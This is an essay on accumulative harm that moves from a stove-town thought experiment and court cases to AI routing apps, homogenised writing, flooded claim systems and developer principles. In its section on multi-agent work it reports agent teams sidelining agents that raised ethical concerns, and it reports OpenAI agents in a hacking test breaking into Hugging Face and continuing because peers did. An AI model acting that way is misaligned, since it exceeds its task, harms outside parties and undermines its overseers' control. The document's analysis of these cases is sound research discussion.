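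In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), a student had broken a federal law by taking a handgun to his school in Texas. The government argued that guns near schools add to the cost of violent crime and damage education, and so harm the national economy. By five votes to four, the Court held that Congress had exceeded its power. The majority said that carrying a gun near a school was not an economic activity, and thought the government's reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything. The dissenting judges would have considered the effect of all guns near schools together.

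In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), two Californians who used cannabis on medical advice, as their state's law allowed, asked the Supreme Court to consider patients like themselves as a separate group. The majority refused, partly because officials would find it hard to tell home-grown cannabis from any other, and some of it might reach the illegal market. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in dissent that medical use under state law was a distinct activity, and that nobody had shown it had a substantial effect on the wider market.

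These cases were about the limits of federal power, so they don't settle which preferences a town should discount or limit. But the judges faced similar problems. The farmers belonged in one group because their wheat affected the same price, just as the stoves affect the same air. *Lopez* is a reason to be wary of long causal chains. If a couple's wish for children counted towards the smoke because the children might one day want stoves, hardly any wish would fall outside the group.

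*Raich* raises the problem of telling harmless cases from harmful ones. A household whose chimney filter removes all the smoke should not count towards the cap. If inspectors can't tell working filters from broken ones, the council may have to count that household anyway, but it should admit it is doing so for convenience.

### Too many groups to search

A tester can't avoid these arguments by checking every possible group of preferences, because 1,000 preferences have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹. A computer that checked a billion billion subsets every second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Checking only small groups would be manageable, since there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, but in the stove town every group of 500 or fewer would pass.

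If any combination of preferences might be the harmful one, there is no reliable shortcut. The council can manage only because it knows something about how smoke does harm. If the fires are all alike, only the number burning matters, so there are 1,001 cases to consider instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If more fires never make the air better, the council can find the threshold in about ten steps by repeatedly halving the range. In the lake example, where groups of 20, 30 and 40 people release three different chemicals respectively, there are about 10²⁷ possible sets of releases but only 26,691 combinations of how many people release each chemical.

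A tester therefore needs a causal model, an account of what causes what, to pick out the groups worth checking. The most natural way to build one is to work backwards from the people who might suffer. The residents have weak lungs, smoke damages lungs, and stoves and bonfires make smoke, so the tester would look at the wishes that someone could satisfy only by lighting a fire.

This is harder when the contributions differ. Kahn discusses an example from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, in which working-class single mothers in American cities are at risk of homelessness. The causes include government rules, zoning decisions, landlords' policies, common attitudes, and the choices of businesses and consumers. A tester who grouped only similar preferences would never put these together. A causal model might connect them, but only if its builders already understood the problem. A joint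 test will miss any harm that its model leaves out.

### Sharing out 500 fires

Once the council has identified the group and set a cap, it still has to choose which households get fires. So far every household has valued a fire equally. Suppose instead that half the households have no other heating and value a fire at 3 units, while the other half have electric heaters and value it at 1. The best number of fires is still 500 in both versions of the example, but the total value now depends on who gets them.

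| Rule | Total enjoyment | Which unheated homes get fires |
|---|---:|---|
| First come, first served | 500 to 1,500 | Anywhere from none to all 500 |
| Lottery | About 1,000 | About 250 |
| Alternate evenings | 1,000 | All 500, every other evening |
| Priority by need | 1,500 | All 500 |
| Charge between 1 and 3 units | 1,500 | All 500, if they can pay |

**First come, first served** is cheap to run, and officials do not have to judge anybody's reasons. A household that already has a permit can also rely on it when buying a stove. But if the households with heaters apply first, they take every place, and the total is only 500. Early applicants may just have had spare time or heard about the scheme before their neighbours did.

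Making people queue in person would favour those who want fires more, but the waiting would cancel out much of their enjoyment. Suppose waiting is equally burdensome for everybody. Households with heaters would give up once the burden exceeded 1 unit, leaving the 500 unheated households to collect the permits. Each of them would have lost about 1 unit by waiting, which would reduce their combined enjoyment from 1,500 units to about 1,000. In practice, waiting is harder for some people than for others, and a parent with two jobs may not be able to queue at all.

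**A lottery** gives every household the same chance, and nobody can improve their chances by rushing or exaggerating their need. When all the households valued fires equally, it was hard to think of a fairer rule. Here it leaves about 250 unheated homes cold while about 250 homes with heaters get fires. The total would usually fall between about 970 and 1,030. If the council let winners sell their permits, households with heaters would sell to unheated ones for between 1 and 3 units, and the total would rise to 1,500. But the sellers would profit from permits they got for nothing, at the expense of neighbours with no other way to keep warm.

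**Alternate evenings** ensure that no household goes without a fire all winter. The total is 1,000 if having a fire half the time is worth half as much. That may be a fair estimate for a household with a heater, but a family with no other heating might lose much more than half the benefit if its house is freezing every second night. Taking turns also works only for things that people can use part of the time, so a council couldn't use it to decide who may build a new house.

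**Priority by need** gives fires to the households that would lose most without them, meaning those with no other heating. An inspector can check this, so it is more reliable than a household's own report of how much it enjoys a fire, but people can still lie if nobody checks. Suppose 125 households with heaters falsely claim to have none, and the council draws lots among the 625 claimants. On average, 400 permits go to households without heaters and 100 to households with them, and the total falls to 1,300. If every household claims to have no heating, the scheme becomes an ordinary lottery.

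Compared with a lottery, perfect information about heating adds 500 units, so inspecting all 1,000 homes would be worthwhile if each visit cost less than half a unit. Inspecting a sample might be enough. If inspectors visited one claimant in ten, a fine of just over 10 units would, on average, outweigh the 1 unit that a household with a heater could gain by lying.

If having no heater guarantees a permit, some households may put off buying one, and inspections cannot prevent this. The council could reduce the problem by helping unheated households buy heaters, which would also make them less dependent on permits.

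A charge between 1 and 3 units produces the same total without inspections, because only the unheated households would pay that much for a fire. The council could charge 2 units, sell 500 permits and divide the 1,000 units it receives equally among all the households. Each unheated household would then be 2 units better off than if nobody had a fire, and each household with a heater would be 1 unit better off. In a lottery, their expected gains would be 1.5 and 0.5 units. Both groups therefore do better with the charge, provided that money is worth the same to everyone.

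Willingness to pay depends on income as well as need. If 200 of the unheated households could not afford even 1 unit, only 300 permits would sell at a charge of 2, and the total would be 900. An auction could sell the other 200 permits to households with heaters and raise the total to 1,100, but the poorest homes would still be cold.

Where the council can check need at a reasonable cost, priority by need seems the best of these rules, because it protects the people with the most to lose, whatever their income. It also combines well with a lottery. If 600 households had no other heating, the council could draw lots among them for the 500 permits. If only 300 had no other heating, it could give each of them a permit and draw lots among the rest for the remaining 200.

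### Making contributors pay

The council might also ask people to pay for harm that their fires have already done. Jubb thinks contributors should usually pay in proportion to what they contributed. If one factory produced 20 per cent of the waste in a river and another produced 80 per cent, they should pay 20 and 80 per cent of the cost. He bases this on what people can control, since a factory can decide how much waste it releases but not how much its neighbour does. It doesn't matter whose waste did more damage, because that may be luck.

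Jubb limits this rule to people who could fairly easily have avoided contributing to the harm and who can pay without severe hardship. He contrasts the factories with shoppers who switch to a new supermarket and together put the local shopkeepers out of business. To avoid this, the shoppers would have had to keep track of the effects of all their everyday purchases. Jubb thinks it better for society as a whole to provide a safety net for the shopkeepers than to charge the shoppers.

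If all 1,000 fires burned in the step version, each household's equal share of the 2,000 units of harm would be 2 units. A household with a heater could have avoided contributing by giving up only 1 unit, so on Jubb's view it could fairly owe its 2 units. A household with no other heating would have had to sit in the cold, which is a good reason to excuse it and pay its share from public funds. The households with heaters should not have to pay 4 units each to make up the difference, because they could not control the other households' fires.

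Jubb's rule is much gentler than Cooter and Porat's proposal to make each polluter liable for all the excess harm. With 501 fires burning in the step version, each household would owe about 4 units under Jubb's rule and 2,000 under theirs. But the lighter penalty may prevent less harm, and a payment does not repair the damage to residents' lungs. Liability therefore works better alongside a cap than in place of one. Jubb's concern with how easily people could have avoided contributing also supports refusing permits first to households that have heaters.

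### Who sets the cap

Each of these rules gives power to whoever chooses the number of fires. Suppose the council gives priority by need but does not know exactly where the harm begins. A cap of 400 would give a total of 1,200, 300 less than the best possible. A cap of 600 would also give 1,200 in the ramp version, but −400 in the step version. An uncertain council therefore has a good reason to set the cap low, though councillors who simply dislike wood fires could use the same reason as an excuse.

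Other people may also gain from a cap that is too low. Households that already have permits benefit from scarcity if they can resell them. Officials who decide what counts as need can favour their friends, and those who decide which sources of smoke to include can leave out a factory that employs half the town.

The council could make such abuses harder by having one body measure the air and another issue the permits. It could also publish the measurements, hear appeals and set a date for reviewing the cap. These safeguards work best when the rules are simple, because an outsider can measure the smoke or find out whether a house has a heater, but would struggle to check an official's private judgement about which family deserves a fire more.

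## What happens when AI systems satisfy people one at a time

The stove town's council knows it is deciding for a whole town, but an AI system that serves the public usually handles each request separately. A navigation app finds the fastest route for one driver, and a chatbot drafts one person's complaint or suggests a plot to one writer. Many other people may be asking for much the same thing, but a single request doesn't show that.

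### The fastest route for every driver

Road traffic is the clearest case, and economists have discussed it since Arthur Pigou described a version in 1920. In a simple example, 1,000 drivers cross a city every morning by either a ring road or a short cut. The ring road takes 30 minutes however many people use it. The short cut takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. The short cut is faster whenever fewer than 1,000 drivers use it, so an app that finds each driver the fastest route will send everyone that way. Their trips will then take 30 minutes, as long as they would have taken on the ring road.

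If only 500 drivers took the short cut, they would arrive in 20 minutes and the others would still take 30. The average would fall to 25 minutes and nobody would be worse off than before. But the app would have to send half its users along a road that takes ten minutes longer than the short cut.

When 999 drivers are already on the short cut, the thousandth gains nothing by joining them and delays each of them by 1.2 seconds, or about 20 minutes in total. This lost time is a harm that the drivers mostly inflict on one another, like the commuters in Parfit's example, but they can also harm outsiders. In January 2018, the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at busy times because apps were sending drivers through it to avoid the queues for the George Washington Bridge.

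An app seldom controls all the traffic. Suppose 400 of the drivers use one, and it sends all of them round the ring road. The other 600 take 22 minutes on the short cut, and the city's average is 25.2 minutes, which is close to the best possible. But the app's users take 30 minutes, so they have a reason to switch to a rival. A toll on the short cut that drivers disliked as much as a ten-minute delay would produce the best split without requiring any app to give its users slower routes.

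Simulations of real street networks similarly suggest that a navigation app can help when few drivers use it and stop helping when most do. *How Routing Strategies Impact Urban Emissions* (Cornacchia, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) found that carbon dioxide emissions were highest when either all vehicles or none followed an app. Emissions were lower when about half did and the rest varied their routes somewhat at random. A follow-up, *Navigation Services Amplify Concentration of Traffic and Emissions in Our Cities* (Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024), found that the benefits shrank or disappeared once the share of drivers using an app passed a threshold, which differed between cities and services. Traffic and emissions also became concentrated on fewer roads. Real drivers ignore some of the advice they get, so the thresholds are only rough guides.

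### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write stories of about eight sentences. Some writers had no help, some could get one plot idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories. Those by writers who could get up to five ideas scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which meant things like being suitable for publication. The least creative writers gained most, as *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) notes. But the stories written with AI ideas were about a tenth more similar to each other.

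Other studies have found the same combination. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. Because this compares people with a model, it overstates the loss of variety when people only take suggestions. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a similar effect in chess. Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players and found that those who used AI feedback played better, but the players as a whole converged on similar openings.

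*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, also found that people's ideas were much less varied overall when they worked with generative AI. It is less clear how far this extends to other settings, because earlier experiments covered only a few fixed combinations of tasks, systems and users, according to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026).

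*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from users and tested more than 70 models. It concluded that each model tends to repeat itself and that different models give strikingly similar answers. In its best-known example, the models' metaphors about time appeared to fall into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example and did not find the two clusters. They also criticised the original study's baseline, which compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. Some extra similarity remained after they corrected for this. They found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, contrary to the original conclusion that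 developers would have to change how they train models. They did not claim to settle whether the effect is real.

Even if it is, similar stories are mostly a loss of variety and not a harm to anyone. Someone who reads one AI-assisted story from the 2024 experiment gets a slightly better story. After twenty, she may find them repetitive, but she is not badly off the way a resident with damaged lungs is. A harm test would give no reason to discount the writers' wish for a plot idea, and a cap on such ideas would be absurd. A milder remedy is to vary what the system suggests, as *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes.

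Sameness can harm people who rely on a group to catch its members' mistakes. Suppose eleven doctors vote on a diagnosis. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. Now suppose each doctor consults the same AI system, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and adopts its answer. Every doctor becomes more reliable, but the panel is right only 80 per cent of the time, so about twelve more patients in every hundred get the wrong diagnosis.

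Doctors who kept some of their own judgement would lose less than this. But the example still has the structure of an accumulative harm, because if only one of the eleven doctors consulted the system, the panel would improve slightly.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, raise the same worry about public debate. They think journalists, officials and voters who all use a few similar models may come to agree because of what the models have in common rather than because of the evidence. They say the opposite could also happen, if models adapt to each user and confirm what that user already believes. Testing answers one at a time would not reveal either effect.

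### Complaints, claims and the people who process them

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues focus their main argument on public institutions. Writing to an agency used to take enough effort to keep the number of letters within what its staff could read. AI removes most of that effort. They contrast one toxic answer, which a developer can fix by changing the model, with a million polite and coherent submissions that an agency cannot process. Each of those submissions could comply with the developer's rules.

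An office that can process 100 claims a week has no backlog if 90 arrive each week, but if 120 arrive, it falls behind by 20 a week. After a year, a new claimant will wait more than ten weeks. This resembles the ramp version of the stove town.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offer more argument than measurement. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Starting from 2,288 services, they found 84 cases, and in 58 of these government officials themselves said that AI was involved. In nearly all cases, people had used a chatbot to write the text and then submitted it themselves. Submissions became more complicated in about 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. In German social courts, some letters ran to over 4,000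 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues stress that they cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared. They describe the effects so far as moderate. They may also have missed cases, since officials can recognise a chatbot's prose more easily than a form filled in by AI.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 per cent afterwards. The share had been almost flat before the release and grew by about three percentage points a year after it. This is an association, and other causes may have contributed. Cohen-Sasson also used features of the text to pick out complaints that AI had probably helped to write. Courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of these, compared with 53.6 per cent of similar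 complaints without those features.

Long delays harm the people waiting, some of whom may urgently need a benefit or a judgment. But many of the new claimants are people whom paperwork used to deter. The probable AI users in Cohen-Sasson's data were more often filing for the first time, which does not fit the idea that a few habitual litigants caused the rise. The old paperwork limited the number of claims, though nobody had chosen that limit, and it favored people with education, patience or money for a lawyer. A council that discounted AI-assisted claims to restore the old numbers would protect one group of claimants by disadvantaging another.

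The remedies raise the same problems as sharing out fires. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Fees are quick to introduce, but they deter poorer people most. A limit on claims per person treats people more equally, but officials need to check identities to enforce it, and it doesn't prevent 4,000-page letters. Redesigned forms could limit length, but governments take years to introduce them. UK authorities are considering word limits and templates, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, which mentions one complaint of about 200 pages.

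### Agents that each do part of a task

Harm can also build up among AI systems working for a single client. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams of agents built from the same model. Every task put commercial success in tension with ethics. In ten of them, the agents acted as consultants advising a business on problems such as increasing a bank's profits. Shen and colleagues based these ten on cases in which American regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. In the other two, the agents wrote software that recommended news or decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

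With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better commercially than single agents but worse ethically. An AI grader scored the ethics of the consultants' proposals from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.85 for single agents and 0.42 for teams. Human raters, who did not know whether a single agent or a team had written each proposal, gave averages of 0.72 and 0.38 to a sample of 74. Single agents refused more tasks, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap.

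The records of the agents' work suggest why. A manager agent divided the job, and agents given a narrow part, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, dealt only with that part. Some agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns by email, and the others stopped writing to them. The agents' contributions were of different kinds, so this case is closer to Kahn's lake, where each of three chemicals is harmless without the others, than to the stove town. Someone who checked only the web search or only the revenue forecast might find nothing wrong with it.

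The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no general gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that a model's good behaviour when it works alone does not guarantee good behaviour in a team.

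In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and called it a misalignment incident, meaning that the agents had departed from what people intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside its intended task and then wrote "peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike a single wood fire, the attack was harmful in itself, but the agent took the other agents' conduct as given and used it as a reason to continue, as a council does when it approves the thousandth fire because 999 are already burning.

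### What if everyone felt free to do that?

People often object to small contributions by asking what would happen if everybody made them. *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people judge this way. Participants read about a powerful new fishing hook that would do no damage to a lake if a few people used it, but would destroy the fish stock if many did. They judged a man who started using the hook more harshly if many others would have liked to use it than if few would have, although the damage he did was the same either way. Children judged him in a similar way.

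These judgements depend on how many people want to do the thing, not how many exist. Levine and colleagues describe the question as what would happen if everyone felt free to act in this way. In the stove town, this test would permit fires if 400 households wanted them, but not if 1,000 did. It is therefore a kind of joint test that one person can run in her head. But it shows only that something is wrong with 1,000 fires, and a household that treats it as an instruction will give up its fire even if 500 could burn safely.

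In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea for AI systems. In their simulation, GovSim, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and can talk about it afterwards. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each catches 12, only 40 remain, which grow to 80. After the same catch the next month, 20 remain and grow to 40, which is not enough for everyone to catch 12 tons in the third month. Other versions involve a pasture and a polluted river.

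Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested soon exhausted the resource, and even the best kept it going for the full twelve months in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did much better when the prompt told them how much each could take without shrinking the resource if everyone took the same amount. Because the prompt gave them this figure, the improvement showed that the agents could act on joint reasoning, but not that they could work out a safe share for themselves.

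In a 2025 reproducibility study, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues confirmed that larger models could share the resource with or without the extra prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. They also tested newer models, instructions in Japanese, and mixed groups of strong and weak models. In the mixed groups, the strong models could lead the weaker ones to show restraint.

Models that reason more sometimes cooperate less, however. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play public goods games, in which everybody gains if all contribute but each player does best by letting the others contribute. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, cooperated less than some older kinds of model. Someone who reasons carefully about her own effects, taking everyone else's conduct as fixed, will often conclude that contributing is pointless,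 and these models may have done the same. Communication can also help some agents at the expense of the rest. Großmann describes a 2026 study by Nakamura and colleagues in which agents with a common goal could talk privately, and sometimes pursued conflicting goals that reduced what the group achieved.

In all these games, the agents receive a description of a lake or fund that they share with a few others. A chatbot helping someone write a court claim gets no such description, and may have no information about how many other claims the court received that week.

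### Why ratings of single answers carry no signal

Training an AI system on people's choices between two answers leaves out the harm that many answers can do together. Suppose households in two towns ask an AI system for permission to light a fire. The towns are alike except that smoke harms people in the first once more than 500 fires burn, while wind keeps the air clean in the second. A rater sees one household's request and two replies, one granting it and one refusing. The request and replies are identical in both towns, and one fire is harmless in both, so the rater will make the same choice.

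A system trained only on such ratings will therefore behave the same way in both towns, although it should stop at 500 fires in one and allow all 1,000 in the other. A million more ratings would not help, because none of them includes the number of fires, which is what causes the harm. This is a different problem from asking residents to compare 500 fires with 501, since those residents at least experience the smoke.

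Telling raters that fires are generally harmful would not solve this either, because they might then reject every request. Under the formula from Wojtowicz and colleagues, a fixed penalty per fire makes the system approve all the requests or none.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) also point out, in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, that a choice between two answers does not record whether the person likes the chosen answer herself or thinks it better for the public. A driver may want the short cut and also think that the app should spread traffic out, but her click can express only one of these preferences. They analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Many distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request, which is a judgement about a policy rather than a single answer.

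Ratings of individual responses lack information about joint effects, so developers have to get it elsewhere. They could ask raters to judge joint outcomes, such as a city's traffic under two routing policies or a hundred stories side by side. They can also train models on simulations in which many requests interact, or on written principles that mention scale.

### What developers ask their models to imagine

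Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a published document that describes how they should behave. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, the January 2026 version suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. According to the document, Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could follow.

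This resembles a joint test, but it deals with a different problem. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question. A full answer is worth 1 unit to each of 999 of them, and the last would use it to do 5,000 units of harm, so the best policy is to refuse. If 10,000 people send it and ten are dangerous, the benefits are 9,990 units and the harm is 50,000, so the best policy is still to refuse. The policy depends on the proportion of senders who are dangerous, not on the number of senders. In Feinberg's terms this is aggregative harm, like the harm from drinking.

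Nobody in the stove town is dangerous, and the best replies depend only on how many households ask. If 400 ask, the best reply to each is yes. If 1,000 ask, the best outcome is to say yes to half and no to the other half, even though their requests are identical.

Other parts of the constitution come closer to addressing how effects accumulate. It notes that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so consistent mistakes add up, and it asks Claude to be wary of making the world less diverse. It also mentions ideals of universalising, such as asking which principles one would want many agents in the same position to follow. Finally, it asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people need in order to seize power illegitimately. One soldier who refuses to fire on protesters may not stop a coup, but a coup fails if enough soldiers refuse. This argument is about the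 combined effect of many contributions, but it covers only one kind of harm, in which the aim itself is wrong.

OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, seems to have no close equivalent of imagining the whole crowd of people who might send a message. The nearest guidance in the late 2025 version tells a model working on a task by itself to limit side effects and tell the user about them. This could cover a single task that does a lot of damage, but it would not cover a task that does harm only in combination with many others like it.

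### What a joint test would need

To apply a joint test to its users' requests, an AI system would need three things that a chatbot answering one message lacks: a model of how the effects combine, such as how delay grows with the number of cars; a running tally of relevant requests across all its users; and a cap that someone has set, with a rule for sharing it out.

The tally is the most intrusive of these, and a system might be able to do without it by approving requests at random. If the system in the stove town granted each of 1,000 requests with a probability of one half, it would approve 500 on average. This works quite well in the ramp version, where the expected total is about +475. In the step version, the system would approve more than 500 almost half the time, and the residents would then suffer the full harm.

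| Method, step version | Requests | Expected total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grant each with probability 50% | 1,000 | −475 |
| Grant each with probability 45% | 1,000 | +449 |
| Grant each with probability 45% | 1,100 | −244 |
| Keep a tally and stop at 500 | 1,000 or 1,100 | +500 |

Random approval with a slightly lower probability works almost as well as a tally, without any record of who asked for what. But this depends on a good forecast of how many people will ask. If there are only 100 more requests than expected, the total becomes negative. Random approval is therefore better suited to harms that grow gradually, such as traffic delays, than to harms with a sharp threshold.

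A tally does not have to include names. A system could count requests by type and delete everything else, or add random errors to the published count so that nobody could use it to tell whether a particular person had asked. The cap would then need a margin for those errors. Deciding what to count is harder. Somebody who asks how to light a stove may be cold or writing a novel, and the system would have to examine the conversation to find out. People would also have reason to disguise their requests once they knew some kinds were limited.

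One person can also send many requests, especially with agents, so a fair cap needs a way to tell people apart. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for the government services most at risk. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want proof of personhood, which would show that a real person is behind a submission without revealing who. Both are much easier to justify for a court claim, where the claimant has to give a name anyway, than for an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

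A cap would also give the developer a power it lacks when it answers requests separately. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues already worry that the few people who write a model's principles can influence every government that uses it. A developer that decided how many people could get help with planning objections this month would be rationing political participation, even if its forecast of the backlog were accurate. It would also see only its own users, while its rivals' users added to the same backlog. An agreement among developers to restrict a service together might break competition law.

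Most of these harms would be better tracked by the institutions that deal with their combined effects. A court already knows how many claims it receives in total, whether or not people used a chatbot, and a road authority can count cars regardless of which app directed them. Both are also easier for the public to hold to account than a private company. Developers could help by following limits that such bodies publish, as a navigation app respects a closed street. Großmann similarly suggests that developers and the institution should work together when AI agents begin to overwhelm a public submission system. Some harms, though, are not measured by any institution, such as the loss of independent judgement among doctors who all consult the same system. In those cases, the developer may be the only party able to see that so many people are getting the same answer.
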